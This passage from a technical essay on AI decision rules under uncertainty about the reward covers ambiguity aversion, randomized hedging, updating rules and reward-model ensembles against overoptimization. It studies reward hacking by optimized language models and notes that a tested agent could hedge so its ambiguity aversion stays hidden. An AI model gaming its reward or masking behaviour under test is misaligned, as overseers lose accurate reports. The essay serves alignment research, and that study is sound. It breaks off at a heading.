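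Petersen replied that picking a plan does not reveal a preference for it, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same choice again. If the agent meets options it had never considered, its past choices can fill some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that some gaps always remain. Petersen agreed that gaps alone do not make an agent safe to shut down, and Thornley's proposal includes further requirements. Wentworth's objection also has some force for candidate rewards, because an agent that picked A arbitrarily would carry it out as steadily as one certain of R1.

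### What should the default be?

Under Bewley's rule with inertia, each time the agent leaves its default, it moves to something better under every plausible weighting. So as long as the set of weightings stays the same, the agent never ends up with something it expects to be worse than where it started, whichever of those weightings is right. Maxmin gives no such guarantee, since an agent that switches from A to B loses 60 points if R1 is true. But Bewley's rule protects the agent only relative to its starting default, so if that default is bad, the agent may still end up with a bad outcome.

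Doing nothing is the obvious default, and for a narrow tool it may be the right one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers can build tool-like systems with locally coherent preferences that no utility function represents. For example, a translation program does not need preferences about how to improve a town, so it can leave the town as it is.

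For an agent in charge of the town's health, doing nothing may be harmful. Suppose the hidden illness is spreading, so doing nothing scores 0 under R1 and −100 under R2. A, B and C are all better than this under both rewards, so the agent may leave its default for any of them, and the rule does not favour B. If the agent happens to pick A, inertia then keeps it there. A very bad default provides almost no protection, because nearly every option improves on it.

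Designers could instead use the behaviour of careful people as the default, much as regularized training uses a reference policy. The agent would copy these people except where every plausible weighting favoured a different action. If they usually hold festivals, the agent would hold festivals too. This default is better than inaction where people know what they are doing, but in an unfamiliar situation there may be no careful behaviour to copy.

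The agent can also get stuck with a harmful default. Suppose it adds a far-fetched candidate, R3, under which doing nothing scores 1 and option C scores 0. If all weightings are plausible, this one-point difference is enough to keep the agent from relieving the illness, despite gains of 20 points under R1 and 180 under R2. Capping the weight on R3 below 95% prevents R3 from blocking option C, although this calculation requires the rewards to share a common scale.

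A large set of candidate rewards can block most good proposals even if each candidate is sensible. If each one independently ranks a good proposal above the default 90% of the time, ten candidates will all do so for about 35% of good proposals, and fifty for about 0.5%. Candidates that fit the same training data should agree more often than that, but mostly in situations that resemble the data. The agent is therefore most likely to get stuck in unfamiliar situations, where keeping to the default is most useful if the default is safe and most harmful if it is not. An agent that can consult its designers can do better than keep to the default indefinitely by identifying which candidate rewards block a change and asking about those.

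## Randomized policies as a hedge

An agent that cannot ask its designers can still hedge by choosing at random. Option A does well if R1 is true and option C does well if R2 is true, so a lottery between them does fairly well either way. If the agent does A with probability q and C otherwise, its expected scores are

under R1: 100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q
under R2: 80(1 − q) = 80 − 80q

Both equal 50 at q = 3/8. This is the mixture that ruled out B as maximal, since it beats B by 10 points whichever reward is true. The contractor's even odds guarantee only 40, the same as B.

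Most of the cautious rules favour the 3/8 lottery over B. With equal weights, every lottery between A and C averages 50, but only this one scores the same under each reward. Smooth and multiplier agents with equal weights therefore rank it first, as does a maxmin agent whose plausible weights include values above and below one half. Minimax regret selects a fair coin flip between A and C, which has a regret of 40 under each reward, compared with B's largest regret of 60.

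The best probabilities for randomizing also depend on the scale used to compare the rewards. Dividing R2 by four makes C worth 20 under both rewards, and always choosing C then gives the highest worst-case value.

### The minimax theorem

Imagine a game in which the agent picks a lottery over its options and an opponent picks the weighting, trying to make the agent's expected score as low as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it makes no difference which of them has to commit first:

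max over ρ of min over p of EU_p(ρ) = min over p of max over ρ of EU_p(ρ)

Here ρ is a lottery over a finite list of options and p is a weighting from a closed convex set. The left side is the maxmin rule applied to lotteries. On the right side, the opponent commits to a weighting and the agent responds with whatever is best under that weighting.

The opponent's best choice is equal weights, which limit the agent to 50, the amount the 3/8 lottery guarantees. The lottery is therefore also a best choice for an agent that averages with equal weights, since no available option gives that agent more than 50.

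The averaging agent, however, has no need to randomize. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) explains that expected utility is linear in a policy's action probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. An averaging agent with equal weights might do A every time, which would score 0 if R2 were true, whereas the ambiguity-averse agent needs to randomize with the right probabilities.

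The theorem also covers policies that take many steps. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its expected returns under R1 and R2. If an agent randomly picks one of two policies at the start and follows it throughout, its expected returns lie on the line segment between the two policies' points. The available points therefore form a convex region, as the theorem requires. Bade (2022), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, applies the same construction to plans that depend on information. An agent that will see one of two survey results before choosing among A, B and C has nine deterministic plans, and it can pick one by lottery.

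### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa argued against Ellsberg in 1961 that tossing a coin can hedge against ambiguity. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version of his example in which one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportion. A person may bet on white, green or yellow. Many people bet on white, which wins 49% of the time. Raiffa would tell them to toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn from the second urn, there is a 50% chance that they bet on it. This is true whatever the urn contains, so betting on white is a mistake for anyone who can use a coin.

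Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that the people Ellsberg asked could not randomize between colours, because he had already fixed the colour when he asked them to choose between the urns. This defends their original answers, but it does not apply to someone who can choose the colour, or to an agent that can choose between A and C.

Saito's more basic objection is that Raiffa evaluates the coin separately for each colour of ball. One could just as naturally evaluate it for each side of the coin. Heads leads to a bet on green and tails to a bet on yellow, each with an unknown chance of winning. Seen this way, the bettor faces ambiguity however the coin lands.

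### The order of evaluation

For an agent that allows every weighting, the two ways of evaluating the 3/8 lottery give very different values:

| | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the lottery first | min over r of Σ ρ(f) r(f) | 50 |
| Find each option's worst case first | Σ ρ(f) · min over r of r(f) | 12.5 |

The hedge works only if the agent evaluates the lottery as a whole while it is still uncertain about the reward. It has to compute the lottery's average value under each possible reward function first, and then take the lowest of those averages.

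In the setting of horse races and roulette wheels, the wheel spins after the race. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, showed that this order matters for people with non-additive beliefs, as in Schmeidler's theory. Such people may strictly prefer to randomize in the horse-and-wheel setting, but not in a setting like Savage's, where the coin's outcome is part of the unknown state. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, argue that the usual order is harmless for expected utility but rules out plausible ambiguity-averse choices, and they build a theory in which the randomizing device resolves first. The uncertainty-aversion axiom, which favours mixtures, is therefore not enough to show that an agent should randomize.

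Saito's own model allows for both views. Let V be the maxmin value of an option, and let δ, between 0 and 1, measure how far the agent believes that randomizing removes the ambiguity. The value of a menu is

max over ρ of [δ V(Σ ρ(f) f) + (1 − δ) Σ ρ(f) V(f)]

The first term averages the options' scores under each reward, and the second values each option separately. If every weighting of the rewards is allowed, the 3/8 lottery is worth 12.5 + 37.5δ, so the agent prefers it to B only if δ is above about 0.73. If the weight on R1 must be between 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold drops to about 0.56.

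In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020), randomizing is instead a partial hedge because of timing. Nature, the economists' name for whatever decides the unknown, picks one of several sets of weightings before the agent moves and a weighting from that set afterwards. Randomizing helps with the first pick but not the second. Suppose one set has weights on R1 from 0.2 to 0.5 and the other from 0.5 to 0.8. In the first set, A is worth at least 20 and C at least 50, so the 3/8 lottery is worth 38.75. In the second, A is worth at least 50 and C at least 32, which again gives 38.75, so the agent narrowly prefers B.

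*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) discusses a similar distinction in machine learning problems where an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees its reward. In adversarial problems, the opponent sets the rewards without seeing the agent's current action, and randomized policies are important. In the paper's own setting, the opponent picks from a set of distributions attached to the action the agent has taken. Randomizing is then useless, because the opponent can choose the worst case for each action separately.

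For candidate rewards, Raiffa's order usually seems right. If the designers already have R1 or R2 in mind, the agent's lottery cannot change which one they meant. The case for it is weaker when the designers have never considered the question, because they may decide what they want only after seeing what the agent did, and their answer may depend on which option the lottery picked.

### Wald's complete class theorem

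Abraham Wald's complete class theorem of 1947 generalizes Raiffa's argument. Suppose there are finitely many candidate rewards, the agent can randomize, and no available plan scores higher than plan f under every candidate. Then some weighting of the candidates gives f the highest expected utility.

The proof uses the same graph as before. The points that beat f under both rewards lie above it and to its right. They form a convex region that does not overlap the region of available plans, so a straight line through f separates the two regions. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut through the points that beat f. Its slope therefore gives a weighting, as in the proof for maxmin. For the 3/8 lottery, the line runs through A and C, with B below it, and the weights are equal.

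An ambiguity-averse agent will not choose a plan if another available plan scores higher under every candidate reward function. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even when using Wald's minimax rule. This holds only if the agent can randomize and commit to the result. Kuzmics and colleagues apply the conclusion to the maxmin, smooth, variational and multiplier models, and to Bewley's incomplete preferences.

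This removes the behaviour that made these rules look distinctive. B was the standard example of a choice that no averaging agent would make, but an ambiguity-averse agent that can commit to the lottery will not choose B either. B would have to be worth at least 50 to compete with the lottery, and at that value an averaging agent with equal weights would accept it too.

Ambiguity aversion still determines which weighting the agent appears to have, and that weighting can change with the menu. Suppose the agent could also choose option D, worth 0 under R1 and 160 under R2. The best lottery for a maxmin agent that allows every weighting is then A with probability 8/13 and D with probability 5/13, which guarantees about 61.5. This choice fits a weight of about 0.62 on R1, although the agent has learned nothing about its reward. An averaging agent would keep its original weight when D is added.

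The difference disappears again if the agent plans for both menus at once. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether D is available. The best plan is to do A whenever D is unavailable and, when D is available, to do D 77% of the time and A otherwise. This plan also guarantees about 61.5, and an averaging agent with the single weight of 0.62 could have chosen all of it.

### After the coin lands

A maxmin agent has trouble committing to the result of its draw. If it allows every weighting and draws A, it switches to B, because A is now worth 0 to it and B is worth 40. If B is no longer available, the agent would rather draw again, because a new lottery is worth 50. The same happens if it draws C, which is worth 20. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that Raiffa's bettor could keep tossing the coin indefinitely, and might end up betting on white after all.

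Bade proves that this conflict is unavoidable. If an ambiguity-averse agent always carries out the plan that was best at the start, and an unrelated coin toss never changes how it ranks its options, then its preferences must satisfy independence, so it is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, in *Randomization and Dynamic Consistency*, similarly find that agents who stick to their plans are indifferent to randomizing before the uncertainty resolves, though they may value some randomization afterwards.

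As a compromise, Bade proposes an agent that keeps to its plans when it receives evidence but does not change its preferences because of a coin toss. This agent foresees that it would not act on the result of the toss, so it chooses B from the start. Its behaviour shows its ambiguity aversion, but it gives up 10 points under either reward.

Designers could supply the missing commitment by having a separate program make the draw and carry out the result, so that the agent decides only whether to start it. Kuzmics and colleagues tested such an option with students, who each made one bet for $10. Some could choose a coin bet, which the experimenters would place for them according to the toss, while others could only imagine tossing a coin. Before betting, some students watched two short videos, one explaining the coin bet's results for each colour of ball, as Raiffa does, and the other for each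 side of the coin.

| | White, no coin bet offered | White, coin bet offered | Coin bet, when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No videos | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

With both explanations, the students were much less likely to bet on white if they could commit to the coin. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that people who think the problem through would want a way to commit to random choices. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and each group had only about 50 or 60 students. The order of evaluation also does not easily explain the 23% who still bet on white, because the students knew the coin toss would come after the draw from the urns.

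Experimenters can also provide a hedge by accident. Many ask a series of questions and pay for one picked at random, so a person who bets on red in one question and black in another gets the same hedge as from tossing Raiffa's coin. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) found that about half of its ambiguity-averse subjects treated the questions as a single problem in this way. If an AI agent being tested for ambiguity aversion knew that only one randomly chosen answer would count, it could hedge in the same way, and its aversion might not show.

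### Equal expectations and unequal outcomes

Even an agent that keeps its commitment gets only one of the two outcomes. If R2 is true, the 3/8 lottery has a 37.5% chance of covering the town in smiling faces, which is worth nothing, and a 62.5% chance of relieving the illness, which is worth 80. The average of 50 doesn't help the town if the result is the smiling faces and nobody can undo it. According to *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Saito, 2011), randomizing before the state is known can hedge beforehand but not afterwards.

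The agent ignores this spread for the same reason the maxmin player opened drawer A in the Game of Drawers. A little caution about known risks changes its choice. Suppose the true utility of each result is the square root of its score. B is then worth 6.32 under both rewards. The best lottery between A and C picks A about 31% of the time and is worth only 6.18, so the agent chooses B. An averaging agent with the same utilities and a weight of 0.62 on R1 would also choose B, so the choice reflects ordinary risk aversion and is consistent with Wald's theorem.

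An agent can hedge the outcome itself by dividing its resources. If it spends 3/8 of its budget on A and 5/8 on C, and each project's value is proportional to what it spends, the total is 37.5 + 12.5 = 50 under R1 and 0 + 50 = 50 under R2. The town is certain to get some pictures and some medical care. Because nothing is randomized, the agent doesn't have to act on a coin flip, and there is no dispute about the order of evaluation. Dividing the budget also beats B, even if utility is the square root of the score.

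An agent that works in many similar towns can do the same by assigning A to three eighths of them and C to the rest. A separate draw for each town would come close. Over 800 towns, the average score would be about 50 under either reward, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. (The agent would still have to care only about the total, since some towns would get nothing but pictures.)

Dividing the budget works only if the values add up. For example, five eighths of a bridge is worth nothing, and a vaccination campaign may need to reach most people before it stops an epidemic. If each project's value grew with the square of its share of the budget, the same division would score about 22 under R1 and 31 under R2, well below B. The lottery would still have an expected score of 50 under both, because it always carries out one project in full. If instead the first part of a budget does the most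 good, as when a clinic treats the sickest patients first, dividing the budget scores more than 50 under both rewards, and the agent has no reason to use a lottery.

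## What experiments with several learned reward models show

Researchers have tried some of these rules on language models. They train several reward models on comparisons between responses, combine the models' scores, and optimize a language model against the combined score. Each reward model represents a candidate reward. All of them are imperfect, and a strong optimizer tends to find responses that they overrate. This leads to overoptimization, in which the combined score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses improves at first and then declines.

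To detect the decline, an experimenter needs a better measure of quality than the reward models. Some experiments use problems with checkable answers, and others use a stronger model as a judge. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced another method, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters. The gold model labels the training comparisons, smaller reward models learn from those labels, and the gold model then scores the optimized responses.

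### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For reward models R₁ to R_k and a response a, they are

mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ(a)
worst case: minᵢ Rᵢ(a)
uncertainty-weighted: mean of Rᵢ(a) − λ · variance of Rᵢ(a)

The first two rules are limits of the multiplier formula for one cautious reward per response, and the third approximates it. The worst-case rule here is the expected minimum rather than maxmin, because each response gets its own score.

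The two cautious rules need the models to share a zero point, which comparisons do not supply. In the usual model of the data, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the chance that a person prefers response a to response b is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance. The consistency of the labels therefore fixes the unit, but adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. It can still change the choice:

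| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X, with 3 added to model 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y, with 3 added to model 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 |

The mean favours X in both cases, while the other two rules switch from Y to X. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) put their models on a common scale by subtracting a constant from each model's scores and dividing by another constant. They note that this does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt.

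### The first tests

Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. They trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time.

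The first optimization method was best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n responses from the language model. With n as high as 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The main difference between the rules was that, with noisy labels, quality eventually declined under the mean but not under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule.

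The second method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. The two cautious rules alone reduced overoptimization, and Coste and colleagues eliminated it by adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that training on the mean led the language model to produce responses that only some of the reward models overrated.

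An ensemble handles that kind of error best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) confirmed that ensembles beat single reward models, both in training and when choosing among finished responses. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage of training. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases all the members made similar errors.

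### Errors that every model shares

Suppose five reward models are trained on the videos of happy people, and all of them learn to reward visible smiles. They might score option A, the pictures of smiling faces, at 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100. The mean is 98, the minimum is 96 and the variance is only 2, so an agent using any of the three rules would approve A, even though A is worth nothing if R2 is the true reward.

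To see why no rule for combining the scores can detect this, write model j's score for a response as

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the true quality, c is the error that all the models share and uⱼ is model j's own error. The mean is q + c plus the average of the uⱼ, and the minimum is q + c plus the lowest uⱼ. The variance does not contain c at all. Each rule therefore passes on the whole shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal it, because a quality of q with a shared error of c produces exactly the same scores as a quality of q + c with no shared error. Someone has to bring in outside evidence about quality, or make further assumptions about the errors.

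Adding more models helps less than it seems. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of the variance, and averaging a hundred leaves just over 50%. Five such models reduce variance about as much as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them reduces it more than two independent ones would. With five models, the other 40% of the variance appears as disagreement, so an uncertainty penalty responds only to the part of the error that averaging has removed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that training on an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is best for the biased mean reward.

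The remaining error can reduce quality more when there are more responses to choose from. Afrin and Shihab show that if v bounds the variance of the mean's error in a suitable sense, picking the highest-scoring of K responses loses at most 2√(2v ln K) in expected quality compared with picking the best one. Going from 32 responses to 512 raises this limit by about a third.

Measurements suggest that real reward models are highly correlated. A panel of four, from three model families, was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. Using the panel instead of a single reward model reduced the overrating of the chosen response by about a third for one language model and nearly half for another, but it reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

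### Does the minimum beat the mean?

Afrin and Shihab also compared rules directly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in grade-school mathematics, and five reward models scored them. The numbers of correct answers chosen, worked out from the published rates, were:

| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
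| Uncertainty-weighted | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

The minimum beat the mean by one problem, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model was also very weak, with only 3% of its answers correct. Still, the gap between 13 and 44 suggests that the reward models' shared errors, or their inability to recognize a correct answer, mattered far more than the rule for combining the models.

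In a test with PPO, the mean may even have done better. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained four reward models with different seeds on human comparisons and optimized a language model with 1.1 billion parameters against each of the three combined scores. They wanted baselines for their own method, which trains a reward model with several specialized parts and then merges them into one. A separate language model judged pairs of responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each ensemble won minus the percentage it lost, against two versions of the merged model:

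| Ensemble rule | Against the 4-expert version | Against the 6-expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +5.3 | −4.4 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | −6.9 | −10.2 |
| Worst case | −17.4 | −16.8 |

The more cautious the rule, the worse it performed. This evidence is indirect and comes from one small model. Fu and Xue did not compare the three ensembles with each other, and most of the comparisons they did make were ties. Still, the result fits a warning from Coste and colleagues that the worst-case rule can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

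### An ensemble without separate reward models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without using a reward model. The trained policy π still implies a reward, which for each prompt is β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] plus a constant, where π₀ is the original model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a pessimistic ensemble called PEPO. PEPO divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each. In the version used for the main tests, each possible next token, or piece of text, gets a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it.

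The experiments used training comparisons between responses from a variety of language models, and a 70-billion-parameter model judged the results on 805 prompts. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while PEPO improved and levelled off. PEPO's best win rates against the original model were 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The best rival method designed to prevent overoptimization reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

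An ensemble of two or three reward models was enough. With the 7-billion-parameter models, adding more made the results worse, because each member had less data to learn from. The experiments did not include an ensemble that averaged its members' rewards, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from taking the minimum.

A variation on the method scores a whole response by the members' average probability minus η times their standard deviation. The theoretical guarantee needs η = √(L − 1) for L members, or about 1.4 for three, and at that setting the score can never exceed the lowest member's probability. Barla and colleagues found that a much smaller value, such as 0.1, worked better in practice, partly for computational reasons. Under the strict minimum, the sampler rejected nearly every response as training went on and often used up its limit of about 16 attempts. With the smaller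 η, it needed about 1.2 attempts.

### Caution about unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use pessimism without an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the internal features that a single reward model computes for typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unusual, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. They vary the strength of the caution while keeping the reward model the same, but they do not compare a minimum with a mean.

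They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 responses per problem, training the small network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
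| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, they also varied the weight on the penalty from 0, which uses only the reward model, to 1, which uses only the penalty. Accuracy at 512 responses rose from 71.2% at a weight of 0 to 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. A fairly high weight worked best, and its exact value mattered little. Coste and colleagues likewise found that most reasonable values of λ worked well for their uncertainty-weighted rule.

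On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether gave the best results, which is stronger evidence about the quality of that reward model than about pessimism. Some of the gain also came from formatting, because the problems required the final answer in a set form that typical responses used. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that lacked the required format first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

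This penalty works more like keeping the policy close to a reference policy than like being cautious when the reward models disagree. It can catch an error that every reward model shares, provided the response is unusual.

### Training noise and rival meanings

These experiments mostly test caution about noise. The ensemble members differ in their seeds, their share of the data or the model they started from, but they are all trained to learn one reward from the same kind of labels. R1 and R2 reward different things, and five models trained on the same videos may all learn R1. A diversification method such as DivDis would come closer to producing an R1 and an R2, but none of these experiments used one.

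Results can also depend on the choice of judge. When Coste and colleagues' gold model supplied the labels, its scores were correct by definition. Other judges can be wrong, and Afrin and Shihab show that a judge's own mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. The scores of two independent judges they compared had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A lead of a few points on open-ended prompts may therefore depend on which judge is used.

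A better test of the decision rules would fix two models that had learned R1 and R2, then vary α or θ while each model in turn served as the gold reward. The scoring would still favour the equal-weight average, because if R1 and R2 were each correct in half the trials, A and C would average 50 and B would average 40. Caution could raise the average score only if the agent's weights or scores were wrong in a way that caution happened to correct.

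That is probably what happened in the experiments where caution helped. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and using a minimum or a penalty lowers it. An expected-utility maximizer with accurate beliefs would also lower a high score that rested on little evidence. The gains are a good reason to distrust the plain average of a few reward models under heavy optimization, but they can be explained without ambiguity aversion.

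## How maxmin plans break down when candidates are updated

An agent that works for people will keep learning about its reward. If it averages over the candidates, it can use Bayes' rule to update on each piece of news. A maxmin agent has no equally good method, and problems arise with just three candidates and one piece of news.

Suppose the designers wrote three draft rewards and rolled a die. On a 1 or 2 they took R1. Otherwise somebody picked R2 or R3, and the agent has no idea how. Its plausible weightings are therefore (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), with λ, the weight on R2, anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Option F scores 1 if R1 or R3 is true, option G scores 1 if R2 or R3 is true, and each scores 0 otherwise. (F and G are Ellsberg's bets III and IV, with R1 as red, R2 as black and R3 as yellow.)

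The expected score of F is 1/3 + (2/3 − λ) = 1 − λ, which could be as low as 1/3. The expected score of G is λ + (2/3 − λ) = 2/3, whatever λ is. The agent plans to do G.

Before it acts, the designers tell it that R3 is false. Under prior-by-prior updating, the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to every plausible weighting. The new weight on R1 is

(1/3) / (1/3 + λ),

which runs from 1/3 to 1. F now scores only if R1 is true, so it is worth 1/3. G scores only if R2 is true, and the weight on R2 could be 0, so G is worth 0. The agent drops its plan and does F.

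G was attractive because R2 and R3 offset each other, since a lower weight on one meant a higher weight on the other. Once R3 is removed, the uncertainty about R2's weight affects G's value.

An agent that foresees this will not want to find out whether R3 is true. If it learns that R3 is false, it will do F, and if it learns that R3 is true, F and G both score 1. Finding out is therefore as good as doing F from the start, which is worth 1/3, while doing G without finding out is worth 2/3. The agent would give up as much as a third of the highest possible score to avoid being told.

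The reversal also occurs under less extreme ignorance. If λ runs only from 0.23 to 0.43, G is worth 0.67 and F 0.57 before the news, but afterwards F is worth 0.43 and G 0.41. The agent would still give up 0.1 of reward to avoid hearing the news. Randomizing helps somewhat. With the original set, an agent that can commit to a fair coin toss between F and G after the news values the toss at 1/2, so it would give up at most 1/6.

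### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

The agent has violated dynamic consistency, which means carrying out later the plan that was best at the start. It has kept to another principle, consequentialism. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defines this as choosing only by the uncertainty that remains and the results still available. Branches that can no longer happen make no difference, and neither do past actions. (The ethical theory of the same name is a different matter.)

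Expected utility satisfies both for the same reason that it satisfies the sure-thing principle: it is a sum. If a plan does f when event E happens and h when it does not, its value is

P(E) · EU(f given E) + P(not E) · EU(h given not E).

Only the first term depends on f, so whichever f is best after E happens was also best in the original plan, whatever h is. A maxmin agent cannot split its value this way, because the weighting that is worst for the whole plan may not be the worst within each branch.

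No update rule lets a consequentialist agent that makes both of Ellsberg's choices keep both of its plans. Let F⁻ and G⁻ be versions of F and G that score 0 under R3. At the start, F⁻ is worth 1/3 and G⁻ is worth 0, so the agent prefers F⁻ to G⁻, although it prefers G to F. Once it learns that R3 is false, F offers the same as F⁻, and G offers the same as G⁻. The agent must then rank the two pairs the same way, so it has to abandon one of its plans.

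A maxmin agent that abandons its plan after updating its candidates violates the sure-thing principle over time. Siniscalchi notes that this principle, together with Savage's rule for forming preferences after news, is equivalent to consequentialism and dynamic consistency combined. A multiplier agent that obeys the principle therefore avoids the problem. A theory can have any two of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and a full range of attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three. Rectangular sets, plan-dependent updating and infra-Bayesian updating are attempts to work within that limit.

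### Maximum-likelihood updating

The main alternative to prior-by-prior updating keeps only the weightings that gave the news the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. Under the weighting (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ), the probability that R3 is false is 1/3 + λ, which is highest when λ is 2/3. Only one weighting remains, with 1/3 on R1 and 2/3 on R2.

| Option | At the start | R3 false, prior-by-prior | R3 false, maximum-likelihood |
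|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| G | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| F⁻ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| G⁻ | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The maximum-likelihood agent carries out its plan to do G. But if its options had been F⁻ and G⁻, it would have planned F⁻ and then switched to G⁻. An agent that updates prior by prior would abandon the plan to do G but carry out the plan to do F⁻.

The switch to G⁻ makes some sense. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, considers someone who draws a ball from Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with blue and green as the unknown colours, and learns that it is not green. This may suggest that the urn has more blue balls than green, which would make blue a better bet than red. Similarly, learning that R3 is false is some evidence that whoever chose between R2 and R3 was inclined towards R2. Prior-by-prior updating leaves out this inference. It keeps λ = 0 as a plausible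 weighting, even though that weighting gave only a 1/3 probability that R3 was false.

Maximum-likelihood updating can distinguish too sharply between candidates. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, imagines Kate, who is saving for retirement and consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that it is not growing, an outcome to which the experts had assigned probabilities of 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12. If Kate updates prior by prior, she trusts the first expert as much as before. If she uses maximum likelihood, she listens only to the third, although the second gave the outcome almost as high a probability.

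Kovach proposes a rule in between, which keeps every weighting p that satisfies

p(news) ≥ ρ · (highest probability that any plausible weighting gave the news).

Setting the threshold ρ to 0 gives prior-by-prior updating, and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood updating. At ρ = 1/2, Kate drops the first expert and keeps the other two. For the agent, G is worth 1 − 1/(3ρ) after the news if ρ is at least 1/3, so it beats F when ρ is above 1/2. But G⁻ also beats F⁻ when ρ is above 1/2, so no threshold preserves both plans.

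Discarding weightings also makes the order of the evidence matter. Kovach shows that early information can have a lasting influence, because a weighting discarded early is no longer available when later evidence would have favoured it. Of these rules, only prior-by-prior updating is guaranteed to avoid this. That is an advantage for an agent learning from people's comments, because a misleading comment should not count for more when it comes first than when it comes last.

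### Dilation

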